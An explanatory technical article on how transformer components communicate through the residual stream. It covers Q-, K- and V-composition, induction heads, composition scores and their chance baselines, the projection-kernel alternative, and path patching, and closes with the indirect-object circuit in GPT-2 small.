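# Testing explanations of composition through the residual stream

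## What does it mean for two parts of a transformer to communicate through the residual stream?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token that could come next. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, plain networks of neurons) work on one position at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithms inside such networks, and they often say that an early component writes information into a vector that all components share, and a later component reads it. We need a little linear algebra to understand what this kind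 of explanation means before we can test it.

### A running sum

The shared vector is the residual stream. Every token position has one, and no layer overwrites it: each attention head and each MLP layer computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that reaches layer $\ell$ at position $i$ as

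$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the vector for the token itself, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a vector for its position (some models have none), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the output of component $c$. The equation is exact. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model used throughout this literature, $x_i$ has 768 entries.

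Because the stream is a sum, the input of any later component (the reader) splits exactly into the contributions of earlier components (the writers). A component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of input weights, and writes by adding a vector to it. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and seem to subtract what they read there. So information that layer 2 wrote may be gone by layer 9.

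Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component reads it. Most of this operation can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, but the division by the standard deviation of the entries of $x_i$ cannot. How strongly one contribution affects a component that reads it therefore depends partly on everything else in the stream.

### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. In Wang's convention each has shape $d \times d_{\text{head}}$, which is 768 × 64 in GPT-2 small. The head computes a query $W_Q^\top x_i$ at the position $i$ that receives information and a key $W_K^\top x_j$ at every position $j$ that might supply it. The dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, is the attention logit $\ell_{ij}$, and a softmax turns the logits into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head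 then averages the values $W_V^\top x_j$ with those weights, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

The four matrices only ever act in pairs, so two products describe the head completely:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there. Both are 768 × 768 matrices with rank at most 64. A head's values therefore depend on a subspace of at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and its output also lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Two heads can easily work in subspaces that do not overlap, in which case nothing passes directly from one to the other. If the subspaces do overlap, the part through which a given writer passes information to a given reader is called a channel.

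Elhage and colleagues measure such a connection by multiplying the writer's output weights by the reader's input weights. The product, called a virtual weight, acts as a direct link between the two components, however many layers lie between them, because those layers only add to the stream. For two MLP neurons, the virtual weight is a single number, the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. If the virtual weight is 0.2 and the earlier neuron has an activation of 3, it contributes 0.6 to the later neuron's input, ignoring normalisation. This contribution alone doesn't determine how much the later neuron's activation changes, because the activation function is nonlinear.

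### Three ways for heads to compose

With attention heads there are three places at which an earlier output can enter a later computation. Take a writer head $w$ and a reader head $r$. Let $u_i$ be the average of stream vectors that the writer's attention collects for position $i$, so that its output there is $o_i = W_{OV}^{w}u_i$. Now split the stream at the reader's layer into the writer's part and a remainder $s_i$, so that $x_i = s_i + o_i$, and do the same at position $j$. The reader's attention logit is a product with the stream on both sides, and Wang's expansion of it has four terms:

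$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,\ell_{ij} = (s_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK}^{r}(s_j + o_j) = s_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}s_j + s_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}o_j + o_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}s_j + o_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}o_j$$

The first term does not contain the writer's output. The second contains it in the reader's key, through $W_{QK}^{r}W_{OV}^{w}$, which is K-composition. The third contains it in the query, through $(W_{QK}^{r})^\top W_{OV}^{w}$, which is Q-composition. The fourth contains it in both. Wang proves that the fourth term's normalised strength can never exceed that of either one-sided connection, and so does not count it as a separate channel. All four terms are present in every forward pass, so "this pair K-composes" means that the second term matters.

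The remainder $s_i$ can still depend on the writer's output. If a component between the two heads reads that output and writes something in response, the response is part of $s_i$. The expansion isolates the direct edge from $w$ to $r$ and does not describe longer paths through other components.

V-composition leaves the reader's attention alone and changes what it carries. The reader's output at position $i$ is $W_{OV}^{r}\sum_j A^{r}_{ij}x_j$. Put the writer's output, $W_{OV}^{w}\sum_k A^{w}_{jk}x_k$, in the place of $x_j$ and the result is

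$$W_{OV}^{r}W_{OV}^{w}\sum_k (A^{r}A^{w})_{ik}\,x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the stream as the writer received it. This expression has the form of a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would compose into one that attends two tokens back. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head in this way, because the writer's output takes effect through a softmax.

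The number of terms in the stream grows quickly as heads act in succession. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out the stream after two successive heads, each attending to a single position, and gets eight embedding terms, four for tokens and four for positions. Not all such terms matter in practice. When Elhage and colleagues removed every virtual attention head from a two-layer model at once, holding its attention patterns fixed, the loss hardly changed, though they suspected that larger models would use virtual heads more.

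### The induction head

The standard example of composition is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties that a head must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat".

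A single head acting on token embeddings cannot do this, because the embedding of "sat" doesn't encode that "cat" came before it. Another head has to supply that information. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and copies information about that token into the current position, so that a subspace of the stream at "sat" now also encodes that the previous token was "cat". In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the second "cat". This query matches the key at "sat", which contains the copied information, so the head attends to "sat" and copies it into the prediction.

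This is the K-composition term of the expansion, with $i$ at the second "cat", $j$ at "sat", and $u_j$ the stream at the first "cat". For the mechanism to work, the matrix between the two tokens must give a high score when they are the same. A strong connection doesn't guarantee this, since it could join unrelated tokens. Elhage and colleagues checked for matching separately, through the matrix's eigenvalues, and found them overwhelmingly positive, as it requires. The arrangement can be very simple in small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that only four subspaces of the stream are ever active in its two-layer, attention-only transformer.

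Different wiring can produce the same induction behaviour. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes an induction mechanism that uses Q-composition. At the second "cat", an early duplicate-token head attends to the first "cat" and writes its position to the residual stream. A later head uses that position in its query to find the token that followed the first "cat". The information a later head reads can also come from more than one head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies a model in which one head gives most of its attention to the previous token, but the weights behind that behaviour span several heads of the layer.

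### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the previous token was *cat*". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, and that the vector's size along that direction gives the feature's strength. If all directions had to be perpendicular, 768 dimensions could hold at most 768 features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) show in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can hold more. They trained a small model to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the model kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 90 percent of the time, the model kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

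This is superposition, and it causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) states the general condition that two features interfere whenever the inner product of their directions is not zero. The interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because two of them are seldom active together. It is unclear how far the toy model's geometry carries over to real language models, as its makers say, but space in the residual stream is certainly scarce. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream. A component reading from the stream will therefore pick up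 a little of nearly everything, so the existence of some connection between two components means little.

A circuit is a set of components, and the edges between them, that together carry out a task. One of the smallest circuits consists of the previous-token head, the induction head and the K-composition edge that joins them.

### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose that someone says of such a circuit that head A communicates with head B. The sentence can assert any of the following:

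1. The weights permit it.
2. A sends the signal on these inputs.
3. B responds to it.
4. The model's behaviour depends on that route.
5. No other route does the same work.

Each test in the following sections addresses only some of these claims. For instance, a composition score is calculated from the weights alone, whereas path patching changes what one component passes to another while the model runs.

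The least demanding of the five claims is that the weights permit a connection. This is false only if the product of the reader's and writer's matrices is zero, so for trained weights the connection is a matter of degree. Wang scored every eligible pair of components in seven models from their weights and says the resulting map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic".

Whether A sends anything depends on the text. When the current token has not appeared earlier, an induction head attends to the start of the sequence, where its value vector tends to be small, so it adds almost nothing to the stream. Its weights and its virtual weights to every later component are the same as they would be on text full of repetitions.

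A signal from A can also reach B and have little or no effect. If A's output raises B's attention logits equally at every source position, the softmax cancels the increase. If one position's logit is already far above the others, raising it further barely changes B's attention. Showing that B responds therefore requires looking at B's own computation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this for one head and one pair of tokens at a time, looking for the few upstream contributions that cause the head to attend from one token to the other. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that low-dimensional signals between heads in GPT-2 affect both the attention of later heads and the model's success at identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

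People most often want to claim that a behaviour depends on a route, but the common experiment tests whether it depends on a component. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, set the outputs of candidate induction heads to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing equally many random heads in the same layers. In every model tested, a group of three to six heads proved necessary for the copying task. The control is good, although the three largest models started from a baseline of only 1.0 to 4.8 percent on the synthetic test. But zeroing a head deletes its output for all later components at once, so the result doesn't show which of the head's many outgoing edges the behaviour depends on.

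Redundancy complicates this. Wang measured how much better GPT-2 small predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears, then froze the outputs of the five heads that behave as induction heads. This removed 60.8 percent of the gain, so roughly two fifths of the copying happened by some other route. Freezing a group of thirty heads that included those five removed 94.7 percent, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for matched random groups. Freezing most of the other twenty-five heads one at a time has very little effect, so an experimenter who tested them only that way would have concluded that none of them contributes to induction.

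The substitute route may also compute something slightly different. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning, and finds that the two kinds operate independently. Removing the token-copying heads makes models paraphrase passages they would otherwise repeat word for word. A test that scored only the meaning of the output could miss this change.

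## What does a composition score measure, and when is it high?

Connections in trained weights are a matter of degree, so a claim that one head writes to another needs a measure of the connection's strength and a standard to compare it with. The usual measure is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021.

### The formula

Let $W$ be the writer's matrix and $R$ the reader's. The score is

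$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms removes the overall size of the matrices, so $C$ always lies between 0 and 1. When the writer is a head, $W$ is its OV matrix. The reader's matrix depends on the kind of composition:

$$R_K = W_{QK}^{r}, \qquad R_Q = (W_{QK}^{r})^\top, \qquad R_V = W_{OV}^{r}$$

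Q-composition needs the transpose because the attention logit $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}x_j$ has the query side on the left of the matrix and the key side on the right. Without the transpose, the formula would give the K-composition score.

Wang explains why the full QK matrix, $W_QW_K^\top$, is a better choice for measuring K-composition than the reader's key weights $W_K$ alone. If no query matches a key direction, a signal in that direction cannot change where the head attends. The QK matrix gives such a direction almost no weight, while $W_K$ alone would count it in full.

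Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a two-layer, attention-only model. They subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, and most pairs of heads came out below that baseline. Only K-composition with a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, stood out. They later found a bug in their code, which had saved time by moving a factor from one end of the matrix product to the other before taking the norm. That move doesn't change the trace or eigenvalues, but it does change the Frobenius norm. The published diagram had in effect shown how much a later head builds its query from the subspace that an earlier head moves data into. This quantity responds strongly to induction and filters out most other composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends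 to the last several tokens.

### A weighted average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition shows what makes the score high. It writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which takes in one direction, scales it by a gain, and puts out another direction:

$$R = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top, \qquad W = \sum_\ell s_\ell\,a_\ell b_\ell^\top$$

The reader takes in the directions $v_k$ with gains $\sigma_k$, and the writer puts out the directions $a_\ell$ with gains $s_\ell$. All of these are unit vectors, and the vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying the two sums gives

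$$RW = \sum_{k,\ell}\sigma_k s_\ell\,(v_k^\top a_\ell)\;u_k b_\ell^\top$$

The number $v_k^\top a_\ell$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_{k\ell}$ between a direction that the reader takes in and one that the writer puts out. Because the $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $b_\ell$, the squared norm of the product is simply the sum of the squared coefficients, $\sum_{k,\ell}\sigma_k^2 s_\ell^2\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$. By the same rule, $\|R\|_F^2=\sum_k\sigma_k^2$ and $\|W\|_F^2=\sum_\ell s_\ell^2$. Let $p_k$ be direction $k$'s share of the reader's total squared gain, and $q_\ell$ the corresponding share for the writer. Then

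$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

The shares on each side add up to one, so the squared score is an average of squared cosines, weighted by gain. The score is high when the directions the writer writes most strongly are close to the directions the reader amplifies most.

A score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one, but the matrices of attention heads have higher rank. Suppose two heads have 64 equal gains each and use the same 64-dimensional subspace. If their directions match, 64 of the 4,096 cosines equal one and the others are zero, so $C^2 = 64/4096$ and $C = 0.125$. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the two heads distribute their gains.

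If the writer's directions were random, the squared cosine between each one and any fixed direction would average $1/d$, because its squared cosines with any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one and are equal on average. A weighted average of these terms also has expectation $1/d$, whatever the gains. For GPT-2 small, this chance level is 1/768, or about 0.0013, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.036.

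The spread around this level does depend on the gains. Wang derives the exact variance under random rotation, which in terms of the shares is

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2-\frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2-\frac1d\Big)$$

A head that concentrates its gain in a few directions has a large $\sum_k p_k^2$, so its scores vary more by chance. Subtracting $1/d$ from $C^2$ and dividing by the square root of this variance gives a $z$-score, the number of standard deviations between a pair's $C^2$ and its mean under random orientation.

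### One shared direction among sixty-four

Take a stream with 768 dimensions and two heads of rank 64, all of whose gains are equal. Let one of the writer's directions coincide exactly with one of the reader's, and let the rest be random. The aligned pair contributes a squared cosine of 1. Each of the two aligned directions is perpendicular to the other head's remaining 63, so those cosines are zero. That leaves 63 × 63 random cosines in the other 767 dimensions, which contribute 3,969/767, or about 5.17. The squared score is

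$$C^2 = \frac{1+5.17}{4096} \approx 0.00151$$

compared with 0.00130 by chance. The two heads share a perfectly clear line of communication, and it has raised the squared score by 16 percent. In the raw score $C$ the difference is smaller still, 0.0388 against 0.0361. But the standard deviation under random rotation is only 0.000026, so the pair sits about 7.8 standard deviations above chance.

So a very large $z$-score can go with a very small excess. The score also does not distinguish overlap concentrated in a few directions from overlap spread evenly across all of them. In the example, it would be the same if no direction were perfectly aligned and each of the 4,096 squared cosines were 16 percent above 1/768. Averaging over whole heads can therefore hide a signal confined to a few directions, which is one reason to split heads into singular components before scoring them.

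The gains affect the score even more than the geometry does. If the aligned direction carries 20 percent of the squared gain on each side, it alone contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the squared score rises to about 0.041, which is 31 times the chance level. If it carries almost no gain, the alignment barely changes the score.

### Most trained pairs are far from chance

For seven models, Wang calculated these $z$-scores for every pair of heads in which the writer is in an earlier layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that score at least two standard deviations above chance, then the percentage that score at least two below.

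| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

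Before training, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs lie beyond each threshold, as expected from random weights. Training therefore creates the pattern, in two stages. After 1,000 steps, 61 percent of K-composition pairs in Pythia-160m were already above chance and none were below. Scores below chance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and became more common until the end of training. A pair below chance has subspaces closer to perpendicular than random ones would be, so the writer disturbs that reader less than an unrelated head would. In every model, at least half of the V-composition pairs score below chance, and Wang does not determine why.

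A high $z$-score shows that two heads are not randomly oriented relative to each other, but not that much passes between them. The table therefore doesn't show that more than half of all heads communicate with one another. For example, one pair that Wang plots, from head 7 of layer 4 (written L4H7, counting from zero) to L8H10, has a $z$-score of 15.7. With the same gains but perfectly perpendicular subspaces, its $z$-score would be −36. Together, these values imply that the pair's squared score is only about 44 percent above chance. Trained heads can be non-randomly oriented for many reasons, such as a shared bias toward the dimensions that hold the token embeddings.

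Neurons give a cleaner comparison because each reads along one direction and writes along one. Their score is the absolute cosine between the writer's output weights and the reader's input weights, and the full distribution of that cosine under chance is known. Among the 623 million eligible neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, chance would produce about 14 with a cosine above 0.2. Wang counted 140,927, of which 2,066 exceeded 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of pairs above 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This adds evidence from activity to the evidence from weights, although two neurons can also be correlated because both respond to the same thing.

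### Choosing which connections count

In GPT-2 small, 47 percent of head pairs score better than random, averaged over the three kinds of composition. A diagram with nearly half of all possible edges is of little use, so Wang compares each pair with other trained pairs instead. He groups the scores by kind of composition and by the number of layers between writer and reader, then measures each score's distance from its group's median in robust standard deviations. A multiple-testing procedure sets the cut-off so that the expected share of false discoveries is at most 5 percent. In GPT-2 small, this selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges (9,504 pairs times three kinds of composition), or 3.7 percent.

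A false discovery here is a pair that only by chance looks more strongly connected than others of its kind. The 5 percent does not mean that the model uses the other 95 percent of the edges. The method also assumes that real connections are rare within each group. If nearly every reader has a strong connection, strong connections are typical and the method won't select them. Wang selects no edges from the token embedding for this reason, since almost every head reads it.

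In the resulting graph, 6.4 percent of head pairs in adjacent layers have at least one selected edge, compared with 13.9 percent of pairs ten layers apart. Comparing scores within groups gives each distance its own median, so a selected pair ten layers apart may have a lower raw score than an unselected pair in adjacent layers. The figures therefore show that pairs with unusually high scores for their distance are more common at long range, but they don't show that heads communicate more at long range.

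### From the graph to an ablation

The selected edges recovered a known circuit, although Wang used no information about behaviour to build the graph. The previous-token head L4H11 was the highest-scoring K-composition writer into all five of the model's induction heads. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the graph into five communities. One community of thirty heads contained all five induction heads in each of ten runs with different random seeds.

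Freezing these same thirty heads removed nearly all of GPT-2 small's gain on repeated random tokens. Wang also froze parts of the community, holding each head's output at its average, and compared each part with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The results show what each part contributes.

| Heads frozen | Number | Share of gain removed | Median of random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
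| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

L4H11 has the strongest K-composition score into every induction head, yet freezing it removes less than 2 percent of the gain. Freezing the other twenty-four heads removes 13.5 percent, but freezing one of the five random control sets used for comparison removed 36.1 percent, so this result alone proves little. Freezing L4H11 and the twenty-four together removes 72.9 percent, probably because L4H11 and some of the others can substitute for one another. The high score here identified a head that takes part in the mechanism, but we could not tell from the score whether the mechanism needs that head.

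The whole-community result is strong for GPT-2 small. Freezing the community raised the loss on the second block of tokens from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, nearly the level of the first block, where there is nothing to copy. The loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.51 nats. In GPT-2 medium, freezing the community removed 93.4 percent of the gain from copying, compared with 2.0 percent for controls. The results for Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-125M are harder to interpret. In Pythia-2.8B the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, so random sets matched layer by layer had to include 222 of the community's own heads, and they removed 90.5 percent of the gain. Sets of the same size drawn only from outside the community, without layer matching, removed 2.9 percent. In GPT-Neo-125M even random sets from outside the community removed 63.5 percent, and Wang treats that model as a caveat.

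Wang chose this community for the experiment because its function was known, and did not freeze the other four. The controls rule out the possibility that freezing any thirty heads in those layers would have the same effect, but they do not show that each community has its own function. Freezing whole heads also does not test the edges, because the result would be the same if the selected edges inside the community were wrong and the heads worked through connections missing from the graph.

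Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their combined composition scores into the five induction heads, using only the weights. Freezing the top 1,000, or 2.7 percent of all neurons, removed 19.5 percent of the induction gain, while freezing matched random sets removed 0.1 percent. The high-scoring neurons therefore matter for induction, but their contribution is spread over hundreds of them, since freezing only the top 100 removed less than 1 percent.

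### Should the gains count at all?

In the worked example, changing the gain of one direction moved the squared score from slightly above chance to 31 times chance, although the subspaces stayed the same. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, regard this sensitivity as a defect. They propose to ignore the gains and compare only the subspaces. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the writer's output subspace, and let $U'$ do the same for the subspace spanned by the reader's query, key or value weights. The projection kernel is

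$$\mathrm{PK} = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2$$

For heads of rank 64, the overlap between the two subspaces ranges from 0, when they are perpendicular, to 64, when they are identical. If both subspaces are spanned by axes of the same perpendicular basis, the overlap equals the number of axes they share. It also equals 64² times the squared composition score computed with all gains set equal. In the worked example the overlap is 6.17, compared with 5.33 by chance, and it doesn't change with the strength of the shared direction.

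Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures rank connections similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop comes from the selection itself, because choosing pairs that are high on at least one measure weakens the correlation between the two. But researchers draw their diagrams from the top-ranked pairs, and the two measures give different diagrams.

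Yamagiwa and colleagues judged the measures against a circuit that researchers had earlier traced by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Thirty-six of the 144 heads count as relevant, and a good measure should rank pairs of relevant heads near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should get roughly 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The kernel also had the higher average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). The kernel was weakest for connections into a reader's values, where two general measures of matrix similarity did better than it in GPT-2 small and the composition score did better in the Qwen model.

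This test rewards a measure for finding the right heads, even if it links two that have no real connection. The kernel's proponents acknowledge that it also gave low scores to some connections in the hand-traced circuit, and they add that the composition score may capture relationships that matter for other tasks. Neither paper cuts the individual connections it ranks highest to see which ranking better predicts the damage, so the choice between the measures remains unsettled. In principle, both measures can mislead, the kernel because it counts a shared direction in full even if the reader barely responds to it, and the composition score because one or two directions with large gains can dominate it.

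Both measures can also be high for a connection that carries no new information. In the kernel's diagram of GPT-2 small, L4H7 is a hub with strong links to many later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this head attends mostly from each position to itself, so it writes information drawn mostly from the stream at that same position, where later heads could have read much of it anyway. They note that further work would have to separate the head's contribution from what the stream carries without it.

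### What the number leaves out

The squared cosines discard signs. If we reverse the sign of every weight in the writer's OV matrix, the K-composition score does not change, but a position that used to attract the reader's attention now repels it. More importantly, Wang proves that the score stays exactly the same under any rotation of the writer's input directions. Such a rotation could make "cat" write what "dog" used to write, which would ruin an induction head, since it depends on matching a token with itself. The score therefore measures how well the directions the writer writes to match those the reader reads from, not whether the right content arrives. This is why Elhage and colleagues had to check the eigenvalues separately.

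The score also uses no inputs. As Yamagiwa and colleagues point out, the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the typical length of its output when its input varies equally in all directions. Real residual streams vary far more in some directions than in others. A writer may score high because of an input direction that ordinary text hardly ever activates, and a direction with a small gain may contribute a lot because its input is large. The score also leaves out nonlinear steps. It counts a contribution that is the same at every source position, although the softmax cancels it, and it ignores the activation functions of any MLP layer on the way. Finally, a large product of weights may serve no purpose, since some are interference weights, a by-product of many connections sharing few dimensions.

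Finally, the result depends on how the analyst treats layer normalisation. Before a component reads the stream, the normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Wang folds the subtraction and the learned scales into the reader's weights:

$$\widetilde W = \Big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W$$

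Here $\gamma$ contains the learned scales and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The folded matrix describes what the reader does to the raw stream, so it is the sensible one to score. But unequal scales stretch some dimensions more than others, which changes the angles on which the score is based. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this kind of preprocessing substantially changed composition scores in GPT-2 small. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same preprocessing.

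The weights do not include the division by $\sigma(x)$. This does not change the ranking for a single reader, because everything it reads at a position is scaled by the same factor. Along a path through several components, each reading step has its own factor, so multiplying the edge scores does not give the strength of the path.

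## How does path patching test whether a connection is used?

Path patching tests whether a running model uses a connection on a particular text. The experimenter changes what one component passes to another and holds the other routes between them fixed. Composition scores cannot show whether a signal passes along the connection on that text, because they are computed without inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to trace a circuit in GPT-2 small. (This is not the Wang who mapped composition scores.) *APP* (2025) lists it among the most widely used methods for finding circuits.

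### Four runs of the model

The experiment needs a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a counterfactual input, which lacks the information that the writer supposedly sends. Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

1. Run it on the counterfactual input and save the writer's output.
2. Run it on the clean input and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but give the writer its counterfactual output and freeze every other head at its clean output. Save the query, key or value that the reader computes.
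4. Run it on the clean input once more and change only that query, key or value. Let all later components respond, then compare the logits with those from step 2.

The freezing in step 3 isolates the route. Without it, the changed output would also reach heads between the writer and the reader, and their responses would reach the reader too. Wang and colleagues freeze only the heads, so what they call a direct connection includes routes through MLP layers. If the experimenter freezes the MLP layers as well, only the writer's own term in the reader's input changes:

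$$\tilde x_i = x_i - o_i + o_i'$$

Here $x_i$ is the clean stream at the reader's layer, $o_i$ is the writer's clean output and $o_i'$ is its counterfactual output. The reader computes its query, key and value separately, so the experimenter can supply the altered stream to one of them and the clean stream to the other two. With $N$ for layer normalisation and the reader's own weight matrices, the three possible substitutions are

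$$\tilde q_i = W_Q^\top N(\tilde x_i), \qquad \tilde k_j = W_K^\top N(\tilde x_j), \qquad \tilde v_j = W_V^\top N(\tilde x_j)$$

We write $\delta_i = o_i' - o_i$ and ignore normalisation. Patching the key changes the reader's attention logit $\ell_{ij}$ by $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}\delta_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and patching the query changes it by $\delta_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}x_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Patching the value leaves the attention unchanged and changes the reader's output by $W_{OV}^{r}\sum_j A^{r}_{ij}\delta_j$. If we patch the query and key together, the logit also changes by $\delta_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}\delta_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, so the effects of separate patches need not add up to the effect of a joint one.

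The substitution replaces everything the writer puts into the stream, but an experimenter who knows which subspace carries the signal can replace just that part. The experimenter also has to decide where to measure the result. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a network that classifies jets of particles, measured how far each substitution moved the receiving head's output vector. It found effects of 1.19 to 1.45 from one first-layer head and 0.85 to 0.90 from another. Such a distance shows that the receiving head responds, but its output may have moved in a direction that no later component uses. A change in the final logits shows that the behaviour depends on the connection, at least on the inputs tested.

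### What would refute K-composition?

In the clean input "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat". The counterfactual input changes only the first "cat" to "dog", so at "sat" the previous-token head now writes that the previous token was "dog". Path patching puts this output into the induction head's key at "sat" and leaves its queries and values clean. If the two heads K-compose, the key no longer matches the query from the second "cat", so the attention logit between the two positions should fall, along with the output logit of "sat". The same substitution in the value at "sat" should have little effect, because the head uses the value to copy "sat" itself.

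If instead the previous-token head's output at "sat" differs between the two inputs but the key patch leaves the attention logit unchanged, the two heads do not K-compose on this text, however high their composition score. If replacing the previous-token head's output for every component that reads it still lowers the logit of "sat", the head contributes through some other connection.

The result is harder to interpret if the attention logit falls but the prediction stays the same. This could happen because "sat" was so far ahead in the softmax that it still ranks first, or because another head does the same job. The patch then shows that the signal reaches the reader, but not that the behaviour depends on it. This counterfactual also does not test Q-composition with the previous-token head, because that head writes nearly the same thing at the second "cat" in both sentences.

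### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the sentences from the previous section, which name Mary once and John twice and should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. The counterfactual sentences had the same structure but used three unrelated names, with no name repeated. They first searched for heads with a strong direct effect on the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on back towards the input.

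| Reader's input patched | Main writers found | Role of the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Final logits | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Name movers attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it |
| Queries of the name movers | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | L0H1, L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred |
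| Keys of the induction heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Previous-token heads record "John" at the token after its first occurrence |

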